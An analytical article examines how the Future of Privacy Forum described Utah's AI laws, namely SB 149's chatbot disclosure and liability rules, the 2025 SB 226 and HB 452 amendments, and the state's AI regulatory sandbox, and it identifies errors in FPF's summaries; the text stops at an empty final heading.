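# The Future of Privacy Forum's Commentary on Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act

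## The 2024 law and FPF's first account of it

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act requires some businesses and professionals to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, software that composes text, speech or images in reply to a prompt. The Act also stops businesses from escaping consumer protection law by blaming the software, and it created a state AI office that can relax rules for companies testing AI products. The legislature passed it as Senate Bill 149 (SB 149) in February 2024. Governor Spencer Cox signed it on 13 March, the same day the European Parliament adopted the EU's AI Act, and the Utah law took effect on 1 May. Bajowala (2024), a technology lawyer, described Utah as the first US state to enact a major statute on private-sector AI use.

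### The Future of Privacy Forum

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a Washington non-profit, with offices in Brussels and Singapore, that analyses privacy and AI policy. The lawyer Christopher Wolf founded it in 2008. In its *2024 Annual Report* (2026), FPF describes itself as a membership organisation for senior privacy and AI executives and as a public voice for "balanced, technology-optimistic policy". Most of its members are companies. In *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a set of slides for state legislators, FPF counted more than 220 companies, five foundations, more than 55 academics, and more than 20 advocates and civil society members.

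The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) publishes its scale of membership fees. The lowest level, $10,000, is open only to start-ups and non-profits. For $25,000 a company gets a seat on the advisory board and detailed tracking of state privacy legislation, and for $100,000 or more it gets strategic guidance on public policy from FPF's leaders. FPF also receives some federal money, mainly for work on technologies that let organisations share data without exposing it, and the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative support a programme on young people's privacy. But in February 2025 Jules Polonetsky, FPF's chief executive, said more than 90% of the funding came from the private sector.

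The Future of Privacy Forum states in *About FPF* (2022) that it is "not the policy voice of any group of companies" and does not try to align with their views. Its funding is weak evidence of what it thinks about a particular law. But the funding probably explains why a large part of what FPF publishes is summary and comparison, since paying members need to know what each state requires of them.

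FPF also had a closer connection with state lawmakers than most think tanks do. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, told reporters in May 2023 about plans for a group of legislators to study AI regulation together, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. More than 60 joined at first. The group had more than 200 members from over 45 states by October 2024, when the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) formally announced it as the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. FPF convened the meetings, some open to outside experts and others only to lawmakers and staff. A bipartisan steering committee led by Maroney chose the topics. Its eleven members came from ten states, not including Utah.

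The arrangement ended in a dispute. Several members of the group had introduced bills, very different from Utah's, that would make AI developers share information with the businesses using their systems and make those businesses assess the systems for bias. Free-market critics accused FPF of promoting these bills. The R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for 'hiding' work* describes the dispute; R Street, a free-market think tank, was one of the critics. Polonetsky replied that FPF had been a "neutral facilitator", that it had played no part in the Texas bill central to the dispute, and that its federal grants had not paid for the group. He still announced FPF's withdrawal on 25 February 2025, citing the need to protect its non-partisan reputation.

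### What SB 149 required

At a House committee hearing on 20 February 2024, the bill's sponsor, Republican state senator Kirk Cullimore, said that "we believe government should have a light touch" and that the state wanted to encourage innovation. The IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy, reported his remarks in *Utah brings gen AI into consumer protection realm with bill passage*. Cullimore planned to extend existing consumer protection, health care and financial services law to AI and write few new rules for the technology itself. A Utah Legislature presentation lists similar aims for the AI office's testing programme: to encourage innovation, protect consumers, and learn how to regulate AI by watching how it develops.

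The enrolled bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), runs to eighteen pages, and the rules on disclosure and liability take up about two of them. They sit in a single new section of the state code, section 13-2-12. It defines generative AI as an artificial system that meets three conditions:

- it is trained on data;
- it interacts with a person through text, audio or visual communication;
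- it produces unscripted output resembling what a person might write or say, and human oversight is limited or absent.

Each condition narrows the law. It does not cover a telephone menu that plays fixed recordings, because the menu is scripted, or a program that scores loan applications without ever communicating with the applicant. The condition about oversight is harder to apply because the legislature set no threshold for what counts as limited. If a clerk reads and approves every reply that the software drafts, the system arguably has more than limited oversight and is not covered.

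The Act creates two disclosure duties, and the difference between them matters for FPF's later writing about it. The general duty applies to anyone who causes generative AI to interact with a person in connection with the laws that Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, which cover much ordinary commerce. They must "clearly and conspicuously" disclose that the person is dealing with generative AI and not a human, but only "if asked or prompted by the person". An online shop could therefore give its website chatbot a human name and not disclose that it was AI until a customer asked.

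People who provide the services of a regulated occupation have a stricter disclosure duty. These occupations, such as accountancy or nursing, require a licence or state certification through Utah's Department of Commerce. Providers must disclose "prominently", without being asked, when someone is interacting with generative AI in the course of the regulated service. They must do so aloud at the start of a spoken exchange and by electronic message before a written one. Another clause prevents anyone from using AI to avoid the licensing requirement. Lawmakers revised both disclosure duties in 2025.

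The liability rule is shorter and probably matters more to a company's lawyers. A person who breaks one of the division's consumer protection statutes cannot use as a defense that generative AI made the offending statement, carried out the offending act or helped bring it about. If a retailer's chatbot invents a discount, for example, the retailer cannot plead that the chatbot did it. Disclosing the use of AI does not change the retailer's liability. The summary at the head of the bill refers to liability for AI use that breaks consumer law "if not properly disclosed", but the operative text has no such condition. SB 149 also added a parallel provision to the criminal code, under which a person may be guilty of an offense committed with the aid of generative AI, or one that the person intentionally prompted the AI to commit.

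The Division of Consumer Protection enforces section 13-2-12. Its director may impose an administrative fine of up to $2,500 for each violation. The division may also go to court, where a judge can issue an injunction, impose a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, and order the violator to surrender money received through the breach, for payment to the people harmed. If the division wins, the court must award it attorney fees and costs. A $5,000 civil penalty applies only to someone who disobeys an administrative or court order, though IAPP reported it as applying to any breach of the law. The section gives consumers no right to sue.

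SB 149 included a clause repealing Chapter 70 of Title 13 on 1 May 2025, a year after the bill took effect. Chapter 70 covers the AI office and its testing programme. The clause does not mention section 13-2-12, so if lawmakers had done nothing more, the office would have closed but the disclosure and liability rules would have stayed in force. The clause is easy to misread, partly because "Artificial Intelligence Policy Act" is the heading of Chapter 70 alone in the code, though almost everyone uses the name for the whole bill. The legislature later moved the repeal date.

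When the bill passed, Brandon Reilly, a partner at the law firm Manatt, told IAPP that other states were looking for a model and that Utah's example would have "a profound effect at the state level". FPF's survey of state bills, published that September, showed that most lawmakers were then writing a different sort of bill. The survey doesn't really test Reilly's forecast, because it covered proposals from 2023 and 2024, many of which predated Utah's law.

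### The survey and its main category

*U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024) is FPF's review of the main bills of those two years. Most of its twenty pages cover a framework it calls "Governance of AI in Consequential Decisions". A consequential decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's access to things like a job, a home, a loan, insurance, schooling or health care. Laws of this type mainly target algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful or unjustified differences in how an AI system treats people because of race, sex, age or another protected characteristic.

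Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, was the leading enacted example. It lists hiring among its consequential decisions, so software that screens job applications counts as high-risk if it is a "substantial factor" in the outcome, meaning that its output assists in making the decision and can alter it. An employer that uses such software is a "deployer" and must run a risk management programme, carry out an impact assessment and notify applicants before the decision. A rejected applicant is entitled to the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

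The company that built the software, its "developer", must give the employer documentation on the system's training data, limitations and testing. It must also report any discrimination it discovers to the state attorney general within 90 days. Both companies must take "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable discrimination, and the law presumes they have done so if they meet its specific requirements, unless someone shows otherwise.

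Utah's law has none of these provisions. It applies when a person converses with a certain kind of software, whatever the subject. Section 13-2-12 would not apply to the silent screening program in the Colorado example, because the program never interacts with the applicant. A chatbot that answers questions about parcel deliveries makes no consequential decisions, so it is not subject to Colorado's duties for high-risk systems, but it is clearly covered by Utah's duty to disclose on request. Rice and colleagues therefore put SB 149 in the survey's short final part, which covers "technology-specific" approaches, next to bills on watermarking AI-generated images and on the largest AI models. JD Supra's *AI Legislative and Regulatory Efforts*, a legal summary, draws the same contrast, calling Utah's approach "far lighter" than Colorado's.

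The classification is sound, but it captures only half of the bill. The slides for legislators had sorted state measures into three approaches. The third was to amend existing law, including the law on unfair and deceptive trade practices, to cover AI explicitly, which is more or less what SB 149's liability rule does. The finished survey still discussed changes to privacy and civil rights law, but it filed Utah under generative AI and did not mention the liability rule, which makes the Act look like just a labelling law.

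Utah's rules were already in force when the survey came out, but Colorado's were not. In August 2025, Colorado lawmakers postponed their state's rules from February 2026 to 30 June 2026 (Axios, 2025).

### One sentence on SB 149

Rice and colleagues described the Utah law in only one sentence of the survey, writing that SB 149 requires "individuals or entities" to "clearly and conspicuously disclose" when a consumer is interacting with a generative AI system rather than a human.

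That sentence misstates what most Utah businesses had to do in September 2024. The phrase "clearly and conspicuously" comes from the duty to disclose on request, which applied only "if asked or prompted by the person". The survey omits that condition. Only regulated occupations had to disclose without being asked, and the statute's word for how they had to do so is "prominently". The survey does not mention those occupations. It combines the broad scope of the first rule with the second rule's requirement to disclose unasked, and so describes a general duty of up-front disclosure that the legislature had not enacted. A retailer relying on the survey would have put an unnecessary notice on a chatbot, which is harmless. The error is more serious for legislators in other states who want to know how far Utah went, and legislators were part of the survey's intended readership.

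The distinction was easy to find in other accounts of the law. IAPP explained it when the bill passed, noting that telemarketers, for instance, would have to disclose a chatbot "only if asked to do so". *Utah’s AI Policy Act Now Effective* (2024), from the law firm Hunton, sets out the separate duties, and JD Supra's summary lists the on-request rule first.

The sentence also leaves out the penalties, the AI office, and the testing programme with its power to relax rules, which took up more of the bill's new text than the disclosure section did. Some of these omissions are due to brevity. The authors were illustrating one point, that lawmakers worried about generative AI had mostly turned to transparency, and they gave two California bills about the same amount of space. One sentence could not have covered the whole Act, but adding "if asked" would have made it accurate on the general duty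 to disclose.

The survey also gives no arguments for or against requiring a chatbot to identify itself, or for or against Utah's choice to require this mostly on request. Elsewhere, it sets out arguments over contested points in boxes headed "Considerations". One box covers how large a part AI must play in a decision before a law applies. Industry representatives feared that a low threshold would cover calculators and spreadsheets, while civil rights groups feared that a high one would let companies avoid the law by having a human rubber-stamp the result. Neither side was happy with Colorado's intermediate threshold. There are similar boxes on audits, enforcement and the largest AI models, but none on the rules for disclosing generative AI.

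Rice and colleagues came closest to stating a preference in their conclusion, where they wrote that consistent definitions and principles across states would be "crucial" for business compliance and individual rights. In its launch post, *FPF Unveils Report on Emerging Trends in U.S. State AI Regulation*, FPF called the consequential-decisions framework the most comprehensive approach to specific AI risks. This is thin evidence that FPF preferred Colorado's approach to Utah's, though someone already suspicious of FPF could read it that way. "Comprehensive" describes scope, and many companies and free-market groups would use the word as a complaint.

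### What else FPF published in 2024

The documents related to the survey add very little. The Future of Privacy Forum's slides and a four-page preview from July 2024 are both titled *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation*. The preview says the full version will discuss generative AI, and FPF counted 17 enacted AI bills in the slides, but neither document names Utah.

The survey's supplement, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Report Supplement* (2024), lists SB 149 as "Technology-specific (Generative AI)" in a table of seventeen laws, bills and draft rules. Of the seven measures with a label of that kind, it is the only one enacted; the other six were bills in California and New York. The supplement's remaining tables quote statutory language at length, including model wording for notices to individuals, but they quote nothing from Utah because they cover only the consequential-decisions framework.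 The first table also links to FPF's own work on the measures. It links to a policy brief and a two-page summary for Colorado and to a blog post each for Connecticut and Minnesota, but has no links for Utah or the other thirteen entries. Those thirteen include enacted laws in Illinois and New York City, so the lack of a link does not suggest that FPF was particularly indifferent to Utah.

FPF appears to have published no separate analysis of SB 149 in 2024, and no testimony on the bill or statement supporting or opposing it has come to light. FPF's staff worked directly with state policymakers on numerous proposals that year, so they may have spoken privately with Utah's legislators, but there is no public record of it. IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, a December 2024 open letter from members of the working group, lists Utah among the states with transparency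 laws, including a right to know when one is interacting with an AI system. However, the letter was written by lawmakers and cannot be taken as FPF's opinion.

Utah is also missing from the selection of the year's publications in FPF's annual report for 2024, which features the Colorado summary and the state survey. The report's overview of US developments calls Colorado "the first to enact state AI legislation". This is false, because Governor Cox had signed Utah's SB 149 two months before Colorado's Act became law. Other passages state more carefully that Colorado passed the first *comprehensive* AI law.

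## The 2025 amendments and FPF's reading of them

The Utah legislature rewrote its disclosure rules before they had been in effect for a year. Kirk Cullimore, the sponsor of SB 149, also sponsored the two bills that amended it. SB 226 narrows the duty to disclose, and SB 332 only postpones a repeal date. Governor Cox signed both in late March 2025.

Cullimore said that, in hindsight, the 2024 law was too broad. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025), he reasoned that it covered many businesses whose use of AI probably posed no significant harm to consumers. The duty to disclose AI use up front applied to every regulated occupation, so it covered architects and engineers as well as psychologists. Cullimore wanted to keep it for financial, legal, medical and mental health advice, where "the consumer should know up front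 that they are dealing with AI", as quoted in Utah News Dispatch's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025). That article describes the 2024 law as requiring up-front disclosure from all AI chatbots, the same mistake FPF made in its 2024 survey.

### What SB 226 changed

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), the enrolled text of SB 226, repeals section 13-2-12 and replaces it with a new Chapter 75 of Title 13. The new chapter keeps the $2,500 fines and the rule that a business cannot defend itself by blaming the AI. A breach of the chapter also counts as a deceptive practice under Utah's general law on consumer sales, though Davis Polk advised that consumers still had no right to sue under the Act.

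The 2025 amendments narrowed the definition of generative AI, which in 2024 covered software that "interacts with a person". The software must now be "designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer". Davis Polk gives the example of routine appointment reminders sent by text, which fall outside the new definition even if AI writes them.

Businesses must still disclose on request, but the request has to be "clear and unambiguous". "Am I talking to a real person?" plainly qualifies, while "Hello, is anyone there?" probably doesn't, although a cautious business might have treated it as a prompt under the 2024 wording.

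People in regulated occupations now have to disclose up front only in a "high-risk artificial intelligence interaction". Chapter 75 defines this as an interaction with generative AI that involves:

- the collection of sensitive personal information, including health, financial or biometric data;
- personalised recommendations, advice or information that someone could reasonably rely on for significant personal decisions, including financial, legal, medical or mental health advice; or
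- other applications that the Division of Consumer Protection specifies by rule.

Law firms disagree about how the first two items relate. Davis Polk joined them with "and", so the duty would apply only if a chatbot both collects sensitive data and gives personalised advice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Utah Enacts Multiple Laws Amending and Expanding the State's Regulation* (2025) uses "or". The bill has no conjunction between the first and second items, and "or" before the third. In ordinary legal drafting that "or" governs the whole list, so Davis Wright Tremaine's reading is better, and either item is enough for the duty to apply.

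SB 226 also added a safe harbor. The division cannot bring an enforcement action over the disclosure rules if the AI "clearly and conspicuously" identifies itself at the outset of an interaction and throughout it. It is enough for the AI to say that it is generative AI, not human, or an AI assistant. The disclosure has to come from the AI, so a line in the terms and conditions would not be enough. On a website, a permanent label in the chat window would probably satisfy the "throughout" condition. It is less clear what a business would have to do during a phone call, but the bill allows the division to specify acceptable methods by rule.

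The safe harbor gives a business a reason to disclose more than the law requires. If a labelled chatbot fails to answer a customer who asks whether it is human, the business has some protection. But the safe harbor does not affect the liability rule.

### Three chatbots under the old and new rules

The effect of the changes is easiest to see with a shop and an accountant.

| Chatbot | From 1 May 2024 | From 7 May 2025 |
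|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot answers questions about products | Disclose if the customer asks | Disclose if the customer clearly asks |
| An accountant's chatbot gives opening hours | Arguably disclose up front | Disclose if the client clearly asks |
| The same chatbot uses a client's income data to give tax advice | Disclose up front | Disclose up front |

SB 226 hardly changes the shop's position, and it helps the accountant only with the routine enquiry. Even in 2024, the accountant could have argued that giving opening hours was not part of "the provision of regulated services", so the up-front duty did not apply, though a careful firm would have disclosed anyway. Under SB 226 the accountant no longer needs that argument, because opening hours involve neither sensitive data nor advice. The tax conversation involves both, so it is high-risk on either reading of the definition.

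The choice between "and" and "or" would matter if the chatbot only collected the client's income figures and passed them to a human accountant, because it would be handling financial data without giving advice. The accountant would have to disclose up front under Davis Wright Tremaine's reading but not under Davis Polk's.

A software company with no licensed accountant might offer the same tax advice through an app. The up-front duty falls on "an individual providing services in a regulated occupation", so the company has to disclose only if a user clearly asks. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out this limit. The rule therefore falls short of what Cullimore said he wanted, since a person taking financial advice from software with no professional behind it has at least as much reason to know up front. A separate 2025 law, HB 452, addresses this gap for mental health chatbots but not for financial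 or legal ones.

### The new repeal date

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), or SB 332, moves the repeal date of the state code's chapter on the AI office and its testing programme (chapter 72, numbered 70 in SB 149) from 1 May 2025 to 1 July 2027. SB 226 makes the same change. Both bills allowed the extension to take effect on the governor's approval if two-thirds of each chamber voted for it. Otherwise it would have taken effect on 7 May, six days after the chapter would have lapsed.

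The disclosure rules in Chapter 75 still have no repeal date. The chapter does not appear in either bill's list or in the codified version, the Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025). If lawmakers let Chapter 72 lapse, they will leave gaps in Chapter 75, which takes its definition of AI technology from Chapter 72 and tells the division to consult the AI office when writing rules on the safe harbor.

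The Utah Legislature amended Chapter 72 again with HB 320, *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026). The bill revises the office's duties and the testing programme from 6 May 2026 but does not change the 2027 repeal date or the disclosure rules.

### FPF's post and chart

FPF gave the amendments far more attention than it had given the original law. Its blog post *Chatbots in Check* (2 April 2025) covers SB 226, SB 332 and HB 452. Justine Gluck, then FPF's AI legislation fellow, wrote the accompanying two-page chart, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). Both documents are right on the main point, that SB 226 narrowed the duty to disclose. The chart is more accurate than the post, and its section references make it easy to check against the bill.

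The post makes the opposite error to the survey's in describing the 2024 law. It mentions only the duty on people in regulated professions and omits the general duty to disclose on request. It then presents disclosure when "directly asked" as part of SB 226's narrowing. A newcomer would conclude that Utah had no such rule for ordinary businesses before 2025, but the rule had applied to them since May 2024. FPF also wrote that the question could come from "a consumer or supplier", but under the statute the supplier must answer it. Davis Wright Tremaine made the same mistake.

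FPF's post describes the high-risk duty without mentioning that it binds only regulated occupations, so a reader could easily think that the software company in the tax example had to disclose up front. Gluck's chart includes the limit. The post and the chart both join the first two parts of the high-risk definition with "and", as Davis Polk did, which makes the duty look narrower than the statute's text suggests.

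The most consequential error concerns the safe harbor. FPF's post said that clear disclosure "at the start or throughout an interaction" was enough, and Gluck also put "or" between the two conditions, but the statute has "and". Davis Polk states that a business must meet both conditions, as does *New Utah AI Laws Change Disclosure Requirements and Identity Protections*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. A company that followed FPF's reading could show one notice at the start of each chat and wrongly believe it was protected from enforcement. This would matter only if the company breached a disclosure duty, which is the situation a safe harbor is meant to cover.

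The post also gives 7 May 2025 as the original repeal date. The correct date is 1 May, according to SB 149, both amending bills and Davis Wright Tremaine. Perkins Coie made the same mistake, perhaps because SB 226 took effect on 7 May. The error has no practical consequence now. FPF's description of SB 332 as keeping the Act's provisions in effect until July 2027 matters slightly more, because it implies that the disclosure rules will also expire then.

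Neither document mentions the liability rule, which FPF had also left out of its 2024 survey. Gluck's chart lists "N/A" for SB 226 in the "Consumer Protection" row, although the bill is titled "Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments" and its first substantive section is the liability rule.

At the end of its post, FPF wrote that Utah's new laws showed "a continued focus on targeted and risk-based regulation". It also saw them as part of an emerging national trend towards supporting AI development while concentrating regulation on high-risk sectors such as health care, and thought Utah's approach might influence legislators elsewhere. The post names no other state, so in April this was a forecast with little evidence behind it. Davis Polk made a similar but more specific prediction, citing chatbot bills in Hawaii, Idaho, Illinois and Massachusetts. Those bills would require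 disclosure when a reasonable user might mistake the software for a person, which is a different test from either of Utah's.

### The October 2025 report

Six months later, FPF published better evidence for the trend in *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), which tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private companies developing or using AI. Other trackers counted more than 1,000 AI bills that year, but Gluck and colleagues excluded bills that mentioned AI only in passing, updates to criminal law, and bills in fields such as elections and housing that were less likely to create duties for AI companies. They counted 20 of the 210 as enacted, including nine that had passed both chambers but awaited a governor's decision.

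Their main finding was that states had moved away from broad frameworks like Colorado's AI Act towards narrower rules, often about disclosure. Bills on high-risk AI and automated decisions made up about 11% of the total, and none became a new standalone law. This supports what FPF had written in April, although the change in enacted law was small because Colorado's Act is the only entry under "High-Risk AI" in FPF's *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026), a chart of laws passed between 2023 and 2025.

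Gluck and colleagues grouped SB 226 with Connecticut's SB 1295 and rules on automated decisions from California's privacy regulator, as high-risk measures that states had made by amending existing law. They wrote that Utah had changed its generative AI law to regulate "only" high-risk interactions that people might rely on for significant financial, legal or medical decisions. The word "only" is wrong, because other uses, such as a shop's chatbot, are still subject to disclosure on request. The summary also omits that the high-risk rule is limited to regulated occupations and that the definition of a high-risk interaction refers to collecting sensitive data. Elsewhere, the report lists eight laws and regulations that require companies to tell people about AI. The list omits SB 226, although disclosure is the bill's main subject.

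The report also treats SB 226 as evidence that Colorado's definitions remained "quietly influential", even though no state had copied its Act. Both laws use the term "high-risk" and are concerned with important decisions about things like money and health. But Colorado regulates AI that helps a company decide whether to give someone a job or a loan, while Utah's definition covers AI that gives people information for their own decisions or that collects their sensitive data. Influence is plausible, but the shared vocabulary doesn't establish it. Gluck and colleagues cite no drafting history or statement by Cullimore to show that Utah borrowed from Colorado, and the EU's AI Act had also used "high-risk" as a central category.

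The report's most useful comment on disclosure is in a box headed "A New Notice and Choice Regime?", where Gluck and colleagues compared AI disclosures with privacy notices without mentioning SB 226. Under notice and choice, an approach they traced to privacy principles of 1973, a company tells people how it will use their data and leaves them to decide whether to accept. Advocates complain that this puts the burden on consumers, and companies complain that it can block harmless or beneficial uses of data when people haven't consented. Supporters of AI disclosure argue that people who know a company is using AI can better use their existing rights under civil rights, consumer protection and privacy law. Gluck and colleagues left open whether AI notices would improve transparency or "replicate the shortcomings" of privacy notices.

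That doubt applies directly to Utah. SB 226 gives the accountant's client a notice but no right to deal with a human instead, so the client can only carry on or leave. The safe harbor rewards businesses for labelling every chatbot all the time, and people may come to ignore the labels as they ignore privacy notices. Confining the mandatory up-front notice to high-risk interactions should help, because people are less likely to ignore a notice they rarely see. Disclosure on request avoids the problem of too many notices, but it doesn't help people who never suspect that they are talking to software.

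### FPF's comments in 2026

FPF returned to chatbot disclosure in 2026 but does not seem to have published an assessment of how SB 226 was working. Its February chart lists SB 149 as "2024, updated 2025" under "Generative AI Transparency". This classifies the law by the technology it covers, as FPF had done in 2024, whereas in October 2025 FPF had classified SB 226 by use in high-risk settings. Either classification is defensible, because the law applies only to one kind of software and its stricter duty depends on what that software is doing.

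The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (March 2026) reported 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. Nearly all would require operators to tell users that they were not talking to a human. Some would require reminders every three hours, and others every hour or half-hour. FPF noted that recurring disclosures could raise First Amendment questions about compelled speech. Utah's rules are probably less vulnerable to that objection because SB 226 makes repeated disclosure a condition of the safe harbor rather than a requirement.

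The March article mentions HB 452 and an unsuccessful 2026 bill from Utah, but not SB 226. Gluck and Fryc (2026) say their *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* includes only laws that explicitly define or target chatbots. SB 226 is a close case because it never uses the word "chatbot" but does cover generative AI "designed to simulate human conversation". The tracker includes a Maine law with a similar definition of a chatbot, software that "simulates human conversation and interaction". A company using the tracker to check where its customer service chatbot must identify itself would find Maine's rule but not Utah's.

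## FPF on Utah's sandbox and the mental health chatbot law

FPF wrote about Utah's AI office several times in 2025, and more favourably than it wrote about the disclosure rules. It chose Utah as one of five examples in an article on regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. It also credited Utah's sandbox with helping to shape HB 452, the state's law on mental health chatbots.

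### The office and its Learning Laboratory

The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in Utah's Department of Commerce, began work in May 2024. At its public opening, director Zach Boyd said agreements to relax rules would let the office collect early data on how people use generative AI, according to StateScoop's *Utah opens AI policy office, learning lab*.

SB 149 gave the office two jobs under the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program. The first is to research a set of topics, which the statute calls a learning agenda. The office chooses the topics, consults companies, agencies and academics about them, and recommends legislation. It reports to a legislative committee every year before 30 November. The second job is to run the sandbox. Companies that join the laboratory can apply for a mitigation agreement, a contract that sets out which rules the state will relax, for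 how long and on what conditions.

FPF calls the whole programme Utah's sandbox or "AI Lab". Using one name is reasonable because the statute combines studying an industry with supervising tests of a product, but these two jobs can influence a law in quite different ways.

### How a mitigation agreement works

Companies and individuals can apply if they use AI, have or want customers in Utah, and would benefit from relief, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Under SB 149, the Utah Legislature requires an applicant to show five things:

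- the technical expertise to develop and test the product responsibly;
- enough money to meet its obligations during the test;
- potential substantial benefits to consumers that may outweigh the risks of relaxed enforcement;
- an effective plan to monitor and minimise those risks;
- suitable limits on the scale, scope and duration of the test.

The third condition is loose, because the benefits need only be "potential" and need only possibly outweigh the risks. The office has a lot of discretion over whom it admits.

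The relief SB 149 lists is fairly modest. An agreement can reduce fines, give the company a set period to correct a violation before any penalty, and specify when the company must compensate users. The office also offers full exemptions, which the statute does not list but probably allows under its catch-all for "other terms". Every legal requirement the agreement does not expressly waive or modify still applies.

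The office can grant relief only if the head of the agency that regulates the activity also signs the agreement, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. That agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The agreement must list the safeguards and limit the test's area and the number and types of users. If the product harms a consumer or leaks private data, the company must report it immediately. The office can expel a company at any time for any reason.

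SB 149 capped the first term at 12 months and allowed one 12-month extension. FPF accurately described this as "up to two years" of relief, though a company had to request the second year. The office can now grant two extensions, for a maximum of three years. *H.B. 320*, the Utah Legislature's 2026 amendment, also added "joint interpretation agreements", which clarify how a law applies to an AI product.

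The application for health care products has eight steps. The company submits a short proposal of two to ten pages, then a longer one of 20 to 50 pages or more, which outside experts review. It also gives the office a working version of the product to try to break. After launch, it sends data every month and a fuller report every quarter. The office also expects a public report on how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI, compared with how often humans disagree with each other. The company can use its annual report to request an extension or a change in the law.

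### From ElizaChat to HB 452

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy chose mental health as its first topic in 2024. It surveyed licensed professionals and held panels and focus groups. In a presentation to lawmakers that year, it reported that it was already "iterating on legislative language". Public feedback sessions followed in October.

On 2 December 2024 the office signed its first mitigation agreement, with ElizaChat, a Utah company whose app schools can offer to teenagers for their mental wellness. The law reserves mental health therapy for licensed therapists, and the app could provide it by accident. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* says that ElizaChat got 30 days to correct any such lapse. In return, it had to have a safety protocol for referring severe cases to trusted adults. TechBuzz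 News (2024) reported that the agreement did not exempt the company from consumer protection law.

Representative Jefferson Moss sponsored HB 452, and Cullimore sponsored it in the Senate. Legislators introduced it on 10 February 2025 and it became law on 25 March, according to AGORA's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. It took effect on 7 May.

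### What HB 452 requires

The Utah Legislature defined a mental health chatbot as software that uses generative AI to hold conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a licensed therapist. The supplier must also present it as able to provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, or a reasonable person must believe that it can. Apps that only play scripted meditations or only match people with human therapists are exempt.

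The chatbot must clearly disclose that it is AI and not human before a user can access its features, whenever the user asks, and at the start of a conversation if the user has been away for more than seven days. Unlike SB 226's up-front disclosure duty, these duties apply to the supplier whether or not it employs a licensed professional.

HB 452 allows a chatbot to advertise during a conversation if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship or business connection. But the supplier may not use what someone has typed to choose or tailor an advertisement, such as using a message about insomnia to pick one for sleeping pills, even if the advertisement is clearly labelled. Gluck's chart includes both rules, while FPF's April 2025 post mentions only the labelling rule.

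Suppliers also may not sell users' identifiable health information or messages, or share them with third parties. The ban does not cover health information that a provider requests with the user's consent, that the user asks the supplier to send to a health plan, or that a contractor needs to make the chatbot work. Such a contractor must follow federal health privacy rules. Each violation of the disclosure, advertising or data rules carries a fine of up to $2,500.

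FPF discussed the affirmative defense more than any other part of the law, but described it too broadly. An affirmative defense defeats a claim if the accused party proves it. Here the supplier must show that it has a written safety policy covering fifteen procedures. These include involving licensed therapists in development, responding in real time to an acute risk of physical harm, and testing that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. The supplier must also document the models and training data behind the product, file the policy with the state, and have complied with the policy at the time of the alleged violation.

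Even then, the defense applies only to claims under two provisions of Utah's professional licensing law, those on unlawful and unprofessional conduct. A company could use it if accused of practising therapy without a licence, but not if accused of selling users' messages or sued for negligence by a user's family.

Gluck listed the policy and the documentation in the chart but left out the requirements to file and follow the policy and the restriction to licensing claims. FPF's post and its October 2025 report omit them too. A supplier relying on any of these sources could wrongly conclude that keeping a good policy on file protected it from liability in general.

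In the October report, Gluck and colleagues treated affirmative defenses as a way to encourage responsible practices while leaving companies some flexibility, and described governance duties of this kind as "softer" than mandates. Texas gives a defense to companies that correct a violation and otherwise follow a recognised framework for managing AI risk. A California proposal, SB 813, would have let developers rely on certified third-party audits. Utah's version is soft in that a supplier can ignore the fifteen procedures without violating HB 452, but it then cannot use the defense against any licensing claim.

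### Did the sandbox shape the law?

In April 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that the office's discussions with stakeholders, along with the ElizaChat agreement, "helped shape the passage of HB 452". There is good evidence that the discussions did so, but much less that the agreement did.

Cox and Busse (2025), in *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the laboratory consulted hundreds of people and then made recommendations in three areas, which "became Utah's HB 452". Spencer Cox is the governor and Margaret Busse runs the department that houses the office, so they had an interest in presenting it as a success. But the bill mostly matches their account. It includes legal protection for developers who follow best practices (the affirmative defense) and limits on data sales and targeted advertising. It does not include the third item they listed,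 guidance for therapists who use AI, which the office issued separately in April 2025.

The agreement with ElizaChat came late in this process. It was signed only ten weeks before the bill was introduced, which left very little time for a phased rollout in schools to produce evidence. The office had probably made its recommendations to legislators before the agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce lists its newest news releases first, and the release announcing the recommendations appears below the one announcing the agreement.

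The negotiations could still have influenced the law, because officials had to work out what should happen when a chatbot strays into licensed therapy, and HB 452's affirmative defense deals with the same problem. So "helped shape" is plausible if FPF meant that the state learned from drafting the contract. But there is no sign that legislators learned from testing the product under relaxed rules, which a sandbox is supposed to make possible.

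### FPF's case for sandboxes

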